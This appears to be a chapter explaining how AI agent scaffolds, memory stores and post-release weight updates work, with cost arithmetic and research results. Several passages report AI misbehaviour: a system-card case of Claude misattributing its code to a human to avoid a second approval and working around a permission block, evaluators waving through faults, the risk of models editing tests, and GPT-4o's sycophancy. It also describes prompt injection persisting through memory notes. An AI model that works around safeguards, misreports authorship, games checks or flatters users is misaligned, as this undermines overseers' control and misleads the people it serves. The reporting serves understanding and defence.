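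Anthropic then separated the parts. The session became a log, stored outside both the scaffold and the sandbox, where the scaffold records every event. The scaffold calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a command and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, the model receives an error and can request a new sandbox. If the scaffold crashes, another copy reads the log and continues from the last event. The model needs no recovery procedure of its own, because its weights have not changed and the log contains the text it needs.

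A log doesn't always show whether an action was completed. If the scaffold crashes after paying an invoice but before recording the result, the log won't show the new copy whether the payment went through, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. Payment software commonly prevents double payment by giving each payment a unique number and rejecting a second request with the same number.

The new design also keeps passwords and access tokens away from the code that the agent writes. In the single container, an attacker using prompt injection could get these credentials just by making the model read its environment. Now a separate program holds them and contacts outside services for the agent. Anthropic considered giving agents tokens with narrower permissions, but that would have relied on guesses about how much a model could do with them.

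Separation also made the service faster, because a session no longer has to wait for a container it may not need. The median wait for the first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

### When the context fills up

An agent that works for hours can produce more text than its context window holds. Even before that, as the tests of long inputs showed, extra text can make a model less accurate. Scaffolds use several methods to shorten the context:

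- Trimming removes selected text, such as old search results.
- Compaction replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary, usually one that the model itself writes.
- A context reset starts a new agent with an empty context and a handover document describing the work so far and the next steps.

All of these can lose something important, since nobody knows in advance which details later steps will need. A summary of the billing work might include the corrected date comparison but omit why the agent used `python -m pytest`, so an hour later the agent would repeat the command that had failed. Losing the reason for a design decision is worse, because the agent may undo the decision without getting an error.

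Anthropic's session log reduces this risk. Compaction shortens what the model receives, but the log keeps the complete record outside the model's context, and the scaffold can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a mistake. Something still has to trigger that retrieval, so if the summary gives no hint that a detail is missing, the agent may never retrieve it.

An engineer at Anthropic compared resets with compaction in a March 2026 account of agents that build whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as it neared what it treated as its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Resets did fix it, but they added delay and cost, and the next agent depended entirely on the quality of the handover document.

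### Recovering from errors and checking the work

In the bug fix, the failed test command produced a clear message at once, but other errors surface late. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the term control lag for the number of steps between when the scaffold detects a fault and when the model receives corrective information. For example, if a search tool fails and the scaffold passes on an empty list without the error, the model may create a new file as if no matching one existed, then build several further changes on it. If the scaffold reported the failure immediately, the model would lose only one step.

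Scaffolds can also catch patterns that the model misses. A few lines of code can count identical failed commands and, after the third, add an instruction to try a different approach.

Checking finished work is harder, especially when no automatic test can measure its quality. Anthropic's engineer found that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre, so he gave the judging to a separate agent, the evaluator, with its own prompt. A planner expanded a one-sentence request into a specification, a generator wrote the application, and the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would.

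Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed on written criteria for finished work. One stage in building a program for making video games had 27 criteria. At first, the evaluator found real faults but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and revised its prompt over several rounds. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

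He then gave the same request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full scaffold, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold produced games that worked, with some rough edges, at more than 20 times the cost. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so this comparison cannot isolate the evaluator's contribution. The logs are better evidence of that contribution because they record specific faults that the evaluator found and sent back.

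### What fifty calls cost

Each call has to include the whole context again. If an agent starts with S tokens, adds d tokens per step and makes n calls, the total input is

nS + d × n(n − 1) / 2.

Suppose the agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files, and each step adds 2,000. Over 50 calls, the input totals 500,000 + 2,000 × 1,225 = 2,950,000 tokens, although the last call contains only 108,000. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for these models, so the input would cost $23.60. A task with 100 calls would cost $87.20, nearly four times as much, because the second term of the sum grows with roughly the square of the number of calls.

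Providers reduce this by keeping the key-value cache between calls. Anthropic charges extra to store a stretch of text for five minutes and much less to reuse it. With Claude Fable 5.2, storing costs $10 per million tokens and reuse costs $0.20. If every step follows within five minutes, the 50 calls cost:

| Input | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, stored in the cache | 108,000 | $10 | $1.08 |
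| Earlier text, reused from the cache | 2,842,000 | $0.20 | $0.57 |
| Total | 2,950,000 | | $1.65 |

Caching cuts the input bill by 93%, but only while the beginning of the context stays exactly the same. A scaffold that put the current time at the top of the system prompt would make the provider reprocess the whole context on each call. The cache can also expire while the scaffold waits for a person. If a developer takes ten minutes to approve the 50th call, that call's input costs $1.08 instead of 4 cents.

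Output costs $40 per million tokens. If 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step come from the model, the output adds $1.00 and brings the total to $2.65.

At these prices, compaction saves little money. Replacing the first 25 steps with a 3,000-token summary would cut the input to about 1.8 million tokens, but writing the summary costs 12 cents, so the whole task would be only about 7 cents cheaper. Compaction is more useful for keeping the input within the context window and the answers accurate.

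A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to add to a real project, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, averaged $12.82 at its maximum setting for almost the same score. At its own maximum setting, Fable averaged $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting lower.

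### How errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that an agent completes n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. The chance falls below one half at the 69th step.

A check that finds and repairs half of the errors would lower the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% and raise the chance of completing 100 steps to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Reaching 90% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step, so the check would have to repair nine errors in ten. Small improvements in each step therefore make a large difference on long tasks, whether from better weights or better checks.

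Real errors are rarely independent. A misunderstanding at the start of one run can cause errors in dozens of later steps, while other runs have none. Because errors cluster this way, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. Many errors also do no lasting damage, like the failed test command in the bug fix.

A check can repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. If the generator and the evaluator use the same weights, they may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and the evaluator will approve the wrong program. A check that works by different means, such as a test suite or a person who knows what the customer wanted, is more likely to find this kind of error.

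### Subagents and teams of agents

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, usually through a tool call. It receives a task and its own context, runs its own loop and returns a result. Suppose the coding agent has to find every place where the billing program compares dates. A subagent could read 300,000 tokens of code and return a 500-token list. This keeps the main agent's context short, but the main agent has to make another request to get any detail the list leaves out.

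Subagents can run in parallel and use different models. Anthropic's tools, for example, let a cheaper model call Claude Fable when it gets stuck.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger team. Dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of mathematics. It kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so agents could find work that was ready to start.

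In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof without that platform or a researcher directing them. One agent was the lead, with instructions from the scaffold to divide the work and assign the parts to the other 999. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a command line, a file editor and software for Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A shared database let agents claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Git, a standard system for combining code, held the proof.

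The run took 28.7 hours. It used about a third as many output tokens as the first, which had used about 6 billion, and its proof was one-seventh as long. But the agents ran on a newer model and had a head start. They were given a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem, along with the definitions those statements needed and 47 smaller results already proved in the earlier project. The comparison therefore shows that general tools were enough for a strong model with a good plan, but not how much time the simpler scaffold saved.

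Even so, the scaffold was substantial. More than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the final run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a gateway outside the sandboxes handled all communication. The scaffold also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, with encouragement to continue.

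A project this long would fail if no errors were caught. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, however confidently the agent presents it. Few other jobs have a check this strict and easy to run. In office work, one agent can build on another's plausible mistake.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but do worse as long-lived equals with separate goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group got a worse outcome when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

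Naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, the researchers instead prevented agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task. A scaffold can enforce this rule in code.

Speed also causes problems. The code editor company Cursor reports that its team of agents saves changes to shared code at a peak rate of about 1,000 a second, compared with 1,000 an hour for a version from earlier in 2026. Cursor had to build a new system for storing and combining changes. One failure it describes is "split-brain design", in which two planning agents work unaware of each other. A human team might notice such an overlap at a weekly meeting, but agents working at this speed could produce a lot of conflicting code within a minute.

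### Scaffolds that go out of date

Each part of a scaffold reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and a new model can make that assumption wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets because it stopped work early. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so Anthropic's engineer removed the resets. With Claude Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into stages, and the generator still worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours.

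He kept the planner, because without one the generator built programs with fewer features. The evaluator was now a waste of money on tasks that the new model did reliably alone, but it still found faults in harder work. In the music program, for example, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

Finding out which parts still matter takes experiments. The engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically, but the results got worse and he could not tell which missing part was responsible. He then removed one part at a time and examined the effect.

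Games show the same trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, through a minimal scaffold with no maps or navigation aids. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with software that supplied such help. All of these models had probably learned something about this 2004 game from the many guides on the web, which makes it an unusually familiar task but does not explain why the newer model needed less help.

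On short, self-contained problems, extra scaffolding mainly makes up for weaknesses in the model, according to the survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026). On long tasks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue, a stronger model makes fewer errors but still depends on the scaffold to return the information it needs to correct them. They note that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, instead of removing them. The Fermat run fits both views. The team no longer needed a platform designed for mathematics, but it did need sandboxes, a shared record and a way to divide the work. Better models seem to reduce the need for scaffolding that compensates for missing skills much faster than the need for scaffolding that stores records, coordinates work or limits damage.

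### Training a model in its own scaffold

Developers can also adapt the model to the scaffold. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor did this with Composer 2.5, a model for writing software. Cursor started from the published weights of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued pretraining on a large collection of code. It then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor ran this training inside a simulated copy of its scaffold, with the same tools that customers' agents would use.

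When the model made a wrong tool call, the training software could insert text suggesting better tools, then use the corrected output to train the model. After enough of this training, the model should make the right call without the suggestion. The weights then contain knowledge that a scaffold would otherwise have to supply in its prompt. This training happens before a checkpoint is released, so a customer's agent still runs on fixed weights.

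On a combined index of coding tests, Composer 2.5 in Cursor's scaffold scored 63. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 67, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 65, both at very high reasoning settings. But Composer 2.5 beat both models when they ran in Cursor's scaffold. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum setting in Claude Code.

These results are consistent with a benefit from training the model and scaffold together, but they do not measure it. Cursor also used 25 times as many artificial training tasks as it did for the previous version, which may explain part of the score. A direct test would train two copies of the model on the same tasks, one in Cursor's scaffold and one in another, and then run each copy in both scaffolds.

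This kind of training can also make a model harder to use with another scaffold. If its weights have adapted to one tool's name and input format, the model may make more faulty calls when a scaffold uses a different format. A company that changes its scaffold may have to retrain the model, and a customer who buys the model without the scaffold may get worse results than the published scores.

### Models that rewrite scaffolds

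Since a scaffold is made of text and code, a model that can program can modify it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists several earlier systems that modify their own scaffolds, including Live-SWE-agent, which starts with only a command line and writes new tools while it works on a task. The paper's own system lets an agent rewrite all the source code that runs it, including the system prompt, tools and context handling, while the model's weights stay frozen.

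In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a more restricted method with three open models, starting from a minimal scaffold. Each round had three stages:

1. The agent attempted a set of tasks, and software grouped the failures by cause.
2. The same model proposed several small changes to the scaffold, each aimed at one recurring cause.
3. The researchers tested each change on those tasks and on a second set, whose records the model had not received. They accepted a change if it raised the score on at least one set and lowered it on neither.

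The model could edit only designated parts of the scaffold and could not alter the tests. Without that limit, it might have raised its score by making the tests easier.

All three models improved on all three benchmarks. These are the results on the second set of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line:

| Model | Original scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% |
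| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% |

The changes depended on how each model failed. MiniMax's scaffold gained instructions to create the required files earlier, Qwen's gained measures to keep it from repeating failed commands, and GLM-5's gained a way to preserve settings from one command to the next. This supports the survey's conclusion that no single fixed scaffold is best for every model.

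The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used scores on the second set to decide which changes to keep, and some of those changes may have done well on those tasks by chance. A third set, unused until the end, would have given a less biased estimate. The researchers also started from a minimal scaffold, which left many easy improvements to find.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether rewriting the scaffold helps more than using the extra computing power on the tasks themselves. A search for a better scaffold runs the agent on the tasks many times, and that many attempts might improve results even if the scaffold stayed the same. They therefore compared the search with simpler methods that kept the scaffold unchanged and received comparable computing power and feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1,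 the rewritten scaffolds did no better than these methods, and their improvements carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent.

The results were better on interactive games. With equal budgets, scaffolds rewritten for the task beat a simple search method by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing, and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench, another benchmark. This may be because a game's rules stay the same at every step, so a tool written early on can be useful many times. Command-line tasks vary more, and a tool that solves one may not help with the next.

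## Memory carried from one session to the next

A new conversation can draw on earlier ones only through a memory store, a collection of notes or records that software keeps outside the model. An agent's session log covers a single task, but a memory store has to help with future tasks, so the software or the model has to predict what information will be useful.

### One preference in five steps

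With the memory feature on, the date correction by the bookkeeper's colleague affects a payment reminder a week later in five steps:

1. Something happens. The colleague corrects a date in a draft.
2. The model or the software decides what to record. The model may save a sentence through a tool call, or a separate program may summarise the conversation afterwards. Here the result is "Writes dates with the day first".
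3. The scaffold stores the sentence, often with the date and a link to the conversation.
4. A later conversation begins, and the scaffold selects entries. It may take all of them, or search for those closest to the new request, as it would search documents.
5. The scaffold adds the selected note to the context as text, and the model writes March 4 as 04/03.

Any of these steps can fail. The model might record "Wants 04/03 in the reminder to Harris Ltd", which is accurate but doesn't help with the next customer. The search might miss a good note because a request for a reminder doesn't mention dates. Or the model might have the note in its context and not follow it. In all three cases the colleague gets an American date and has to open the store to find out whether the note exists.

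### Four forms of memory

Current products use several kinds of store, often together.

| Form | Who writes it | When it enters the context | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts about a user | The model, or the user on request | Often in every conversation | Leaves out the circumstances |
| Search over past chats | Nobody; the chats are the store | When a search finds a matching passage | Brings back abandoned plans and passing remarks |
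| An agent's own notes | The model, during or after a task | At the start of a session, or when the agent opens the file | Preserves the agent's mistakes |
| Skill documents | People or a model | When the task matches the skill | Has no effect if the agent misses the match |

A skill document contains instructions for one kind of job, such as closing the month's accounts. It can be long because the agent loads the full text only when doing that kind of job. A saved fact is a single sentence, short enough for the scaffold to include every time.

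### How ChatGPT and Claude Code do it

ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, instructions the user has written, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI, the older version of its memory feature keeps a list of separate items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT searches for relevant details when they are likely to improve an answer, so it doesn't go through the whole history every time.

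A ChatGPT user can read the summary or the list, type a correction or delete an entry under Settings > Personalization > Memory. A Sources panel under an answer may show which chat, memory, file or email contributed to it. OpenAI warns that both the summary and the panel can leave things out, so ChatGPT may still have access to a fact that appears in neither.

The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future mentions but leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the memory and any chats or files that contain the fact, and disconnect any app that holds it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A temporary chat creates no memories unless the user later saves it as a regular chat.

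Claude Code stores memory in ordinary text files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions such as how to run a project's tests. The model writes auto memory, which consists of notes based on the corrections and preferences it comes across while working. At the start of a session, the scaffold loads the CLAUDE.md files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes. *Claude Code Memory*, a practitioner's guide, explains that the main notes file is an index and that the agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. The user can type `/memory` to open and edit the files or to switch auto memory off. Deleting a line removes that note from future sessions, unless another file repeats it.

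Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, because longer files take up more context and the model follows them less consistently. For a rule that must always hold, Anthropic directs users to a hook, a small program that the scaffold runs before a tool call and that can block the call.

### Evidence that notes improve later work

The bank agent tested by Tablan and colleagues improved with notes, but it kept handling the same 97 requests. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues tested whether notes help with new tasks. They work at IBM, which uses the memory system they tested in its products. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps for things like email, payments and shopping. After each practice task, the model wrote one to three short lessons about what to do differently. The same model then merged duplicate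 lessons, and the scaffold gave the notes to the agent on 168 test tasks, with the weights fixed throughout.

| Model | Number of notes | Tasks completed without notes | With all notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 207 | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| GLM-5 | 72 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 199 | 39.9% | 51.2% |

Scores varied slightly between repeated runs of the same set-up, and the researchers treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise. DeepSeek's gain of 16 tasks is well above that, while GPT-5.5's gain of about five is borderline. In a second scaffold, one of IBM's own agents, running GLM-5.3-Flash, averaged 87.8% over two runs without notes and 93.2% over two runs with them.

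GPT-OSS-120B's score rose to 55.4% when the scaffold gave it fewer notes, selecting about 29 for each task. The researchers chose this setting after comparing several on the test tasks, so the figure may be slightly too high. Selecting notes also saves money, since DeepSeek's full set of notes raised the number of tokens per task by 78%.

Notes helped most where a model had nearly succeeded without them. On medium-difficulty scenarios, where the agent has to complete every version of a task, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 62.5% to 93.8%. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose only from 4.8% to 9.5%, even with selected notes.

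### The Slay the Spire result

Anthropic tested memory with *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which a player who loses has to start again from the beginning. It reported in June 2026 that access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. If F and O are the two models' scores, this most likely means

(F with files − F without) / (O with files − O without) = 3.

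The ratio compares how much each model gained from having the files, but it doesn't give the size of either gain. Opus might have gained 1 point and Fable 3, or Opus 10 and Fable 30. Anthropic's announcement left out the scores, the number of games and the contents of the notes, so readers can't judge from it how much of the difference was luck.

The result also doesn't show why Fable gained more. It may have written better notes, or used equally good notes more effectively. Swapping the two models' files, as Tablan and colleagues did with their bank agents, would help separate these explanations. Fable reached the final act three times as often, but that reflects its general skill at the game as well as its use of memory.

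The result also does not show that stronger models always benefit more from notes. In the IBM tests, GPT-OSS-120B gained more than GPT-5.5, which had little room to improve.

Another research team built an agent with structured memory for the game's sequel. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that it won 6 of 10 games, while two public agents that kept adding to one long transcript each lost all 5 of theirs. All three used Gemini 3.1 Pro for strategic decisions, but they were different programs, so memory may not explain the whole difference. The agent's memories seemed to work poorly for models other than the one that created them, whereas Tablan and colleagues found that notes helped when passed between models in either direction. This may be because a bank's written procedure is the same for every model, while advice about a card game may suit only a certain style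 of play.

### CASCADE and the choice of past cases

CASCADE stores worked examples instead of general lessons. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, built a system that handles each new question like this:

1. An embedding model finds the saved cases closest to the question. Each case is an earlier question with an answer that succeeded.
2. A small ranking model chooses one of these cases.
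3. The language model answers with the chosen case in its context.
4. The system receives a single piece of feedback, success or failure.
5. It saves a successful answer as a new case, and uses the feedback to train the ranking model.

The ranking model's weights change, but the language model's weights do not.

Guo and colleagues treat step 2 as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to decide whether to keep playing the one that has paid best so far or try another that might pay more. In CASCADE, each case is a machine, and a correct answer is the payout. The ranking model picks the case with the highest value of

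predicted usefulness + α × uncertainty.

Uncertainty is higher for combinations of question and case that differ from those the system has already tried. Suppose a familiar case has a predicted usefulness of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while a new case has a predicted usefulness of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 1.0. Each case's score is its predicted usefulness plus α times its uncertainty. With α at 0.1, the familiar case scores higher, 1.02 to 0.90. With α at 0.5, the new case scores higher, 1.30 to 1.10, so the system tries it and gets evidence of whether it helps.

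The researchers measure the cost of imperfect choices as regret, the difference between the success rate of the best possible answers and the system's own. It has two parts:

regret = (best possible − best saved case) + (best saved case − chosen case)

If the best possible answer always succeeds, the best saved case gives an 80% chance of success, and the chosen case gives 65%, then the first part of the regret is 20 percentage points and the second is 15. Saving more cases can reduce the first part, and training the ranking model can reduce the second. Guo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average regret approaches zero as the run gets longer.

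They tested CASCADE on 16 tasks, including medical diagnosis, legal analysis and simulated housework. Its average success rate was 20.9% higher than that of the same models without memory. Three of the tests show how much came from saving cases and how much from learning to choose among them:

| Task | No memory | Saved cases, untrained choice | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, using a copy of Wikipedia | 35.4% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
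| Multi-step questions, using web search | 50.6% | 53.3% | 66.5% |
| Questions about hospital records | 20.8% | 44.0% | 55.8% |

On the 12 tasks that took only one answer, training the choice raised the average less, from 63.8% to 66.7%. On 9 of those 12 tasks, CASCADE also beat a method that updated the language model's weights.

CASCADE needs quick feedback on whether each answer was right. The benchmarks supply this automatically, but a lawyer may wait months to learn whether an analysis was sound. CASCADE also needs some early successes to save. On a medication task, a model with 4 billion weights failed with every method, so it had no useful cases to build on. The system has not yet been tested with a collection that grows for much longer, and it discards its failures, which might also be useful.

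### Does outside memory count as learning?

Guo and colleagues call this process deployment-time learning, a third stage after pretraining and fine-tuning. They base this on how the system behaves. It improves with experience, and the improvement lasts and extends to new tasks. When they added 134 unfamiliar household tasks to the end of a test, CASCADE succeeded almost twice as often as the model without memory. Jayaram and colleagues describe a similar case in one of IBM's products. An agent tried to submit an expense claim with a receipt in an unsupported image format, and had to convert the file and resubmit. It later used a note from that task to convert another employee's receipt, in a different unsupported format, before submitting.

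A saved note has no effect unless it reaches the model's context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an agent that needed screenshots of a website. Its memory files described a method that had already worked on that computer, but it found the note only after building a tool that risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting. If the lesson had been trained into the weights, the model would not have needed to find the note, though it might still have failed to apply the lesson.

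Another objection is that some skills, such as an experienced editor's feel for tone, are harder to write down than an instruction like "Convert the receipt first." *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared written instructions with weight updates as ways to teach three unrelated subjects, one after another, to a model with 8 billion weights. A method that kept rewriting the system prompt raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain when it moved on to biology. One of the weight-updating methods finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But on tasks in web apps, both an agent with a written playbook and one with updated weights improved with experience.

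The loss in the finance test came partly from making one prompt serve every subject. CASCADE avoids this because a new case doesn't overwrite an old one, which may help explain why it did so well against weight updates. The two papers also used different models and tasks, so their results don't show which approach is better in general. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches by training an agent to use its saved experience better.

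When a system stores a fact or a procedure in a form it can use later, it seems fair to say that the system has learned it, even though the model has not. The case is much weaker for skills that depend on judgment, because the stored notes may capture only part of what would be learned from experience.

### Wrong, shortened and outdated notes

One note in the IBM study was to keep requesting pages of a long list until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the software's default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without notes. The note looked reliable because it had come from many separate attempts, but the agent had never checked its assumption about the limit. The researchers corrected the note by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page was empty.

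A bad note can also lead an agent to try to get around a safeguard. In another case from the system card, Claude had saved an instruction to list a human as the author of its code, because code written by an agent needed two approvals instead of one. In a later session, it followed the note and tried to submit code that way, but a permission check blocked it. Anthropic found nine cases of Claude working around a block in a sample of 886 uses, though not all nine involved memory.

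*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) proposes testing lessons before keeping them. The agent can use a new lesson immediately in the current task, but the system holds it as a candidate and makes it lasting guidance only after later observations match what it predicts. In the page-limit case, this kind of check could have caught the error if a later task had revealed the missing pages.

Shortening notes can remove what made them useful. Jayaram and colleagues first asked the model to reduce DeepSeek's lessons to a small set of rules. The resulting 12 rules read well but raised the score by only 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the full set of 191 notes. Most of the notes (144) came from a single lesson each, and a summary tends to drop such details. The researchers now keep all the notes by default and have the scaffold select from them.

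Notes also go out of date, and IBM's system had no way to detect this. Jayaram and colleagues contrast that system with an Anthropic feature called dreaming, which removes old entries and prefers the most recent one when two conflict. That rule can fail when the newer note records an exception. If the colleague asks for American dates in a letter to one customer in Chicago, that note could replace the general preference. Claude Code's documentation warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, and advises users to review their files. *Claude Code Memory* mentions one user who deletes about 95% of the notes the agent saves, because they matter only for the task at hand.

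A memory feature can fail to save anything. IBM's first test of memory in one of its agents, on 50 tasks, found no significant effect. The team later discovered that a bug had kept the agent from saving any notes.

### Private facts and planted notes

A fact that someone shares for one purpose can turn up in another setting. Suppose the colleague asks a chatbot about a medical condition, then uses the same account to plan a team lunch while sharing a screen at work. If the chatbot mentions the condition to make its suggestions more helpful, everyone watching will see it. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory. It also says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, when it writes a web search, so the search service may receive them.

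Keeping memory stores separate reduces this risk. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats inside a project can't draw on chats outside it, and vice versa. In its healthcare product, OpenAI turns improved memory off by default and tells customers not to enter patients' health information while using that feature. These measures show that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but not how often private facts appear in the wrong context.

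Memory can also make a prompt injection last. Without memory, an injected instruction normally stops working when the session ends. If the agent saves the instruction as a note, later sessions can load it without the document it came from, and it may look like the user's own preference. In a shared project, anyone who can edit the instruction files can affect every colleague's agent.

Claude Code guards against one version of this by listing the files and asking the user to approve them the first time a project's instruction files import text from outside the project folder. Anthropic says the check is meant to protect users from files that other people add to a shared project. The check doesn't cover harmful instructions written directly in the project's own files. Recording where each note came from would make a planted one easier to trace and delete.

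## When the weights do change after release

A company changes the weights behind a product by training a new checkpoint and sending users' requests to it. OpenAI did this every two or three months with GPT-4o, and Cursor can do it several times a day with its coding model. Researchers have also built models that update some of their own weights during use, but have tested them mainly at small sizes.

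### New versions under an old name

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's May 2024 launch. Each involved new post-training, so "GPT-4o" referred to several different sets of weights.

Developers who use a model through an API can often choose between a dated name, which always refers to the same checkpoint, and an alias, which refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. If the bookkeeper's firm uses an alias in its invoicing program, the program may start laying out addresses differently even though nobody at the firm has changed anything. A dated name prevents this until the provider retires the checkpoint. The firm can prepare for the retirement by saving a few dozen real invoices with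 the correct results and testing any new version on them before switching.

### Conversations kept for training

Developers train later versions of a model partly on users' conversations with earlier ones. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* set out each company's rules for using conversations in training.

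| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro. Users can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in the Data Controls settings. | Free, Pro and Max users choose whether to allow training. |
| Private chats | Temporary chats stay out of training. | Incognito chats stay out of training, even for users who allow it. |
| Rated answers | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out. | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. |
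| Other exceptions | Codex has a separate setting for training on a user's full coding environment. | Anthropic may use chats flagged for a safety review to train its safety models. |

Neither company trains on business customers' data under these consumer settings. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) sets a five-year retention period for users who allow training. Anthropic does not train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat.

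At OpenAI, opting out applies only to new conversations. If an earlier conversation has already been used to train a checkpoint, opting out later can't remove its effect from the weights. A user who might want to withdraw something would need to opt out, or open a temporary chat, before typing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

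The problem came from post-training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals to score the model's answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

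As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.85 to 0.72. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70, and training moves the weights towards flattery.

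OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, and those users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI says the measures it uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn good ratings was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the positive results.

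By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours.

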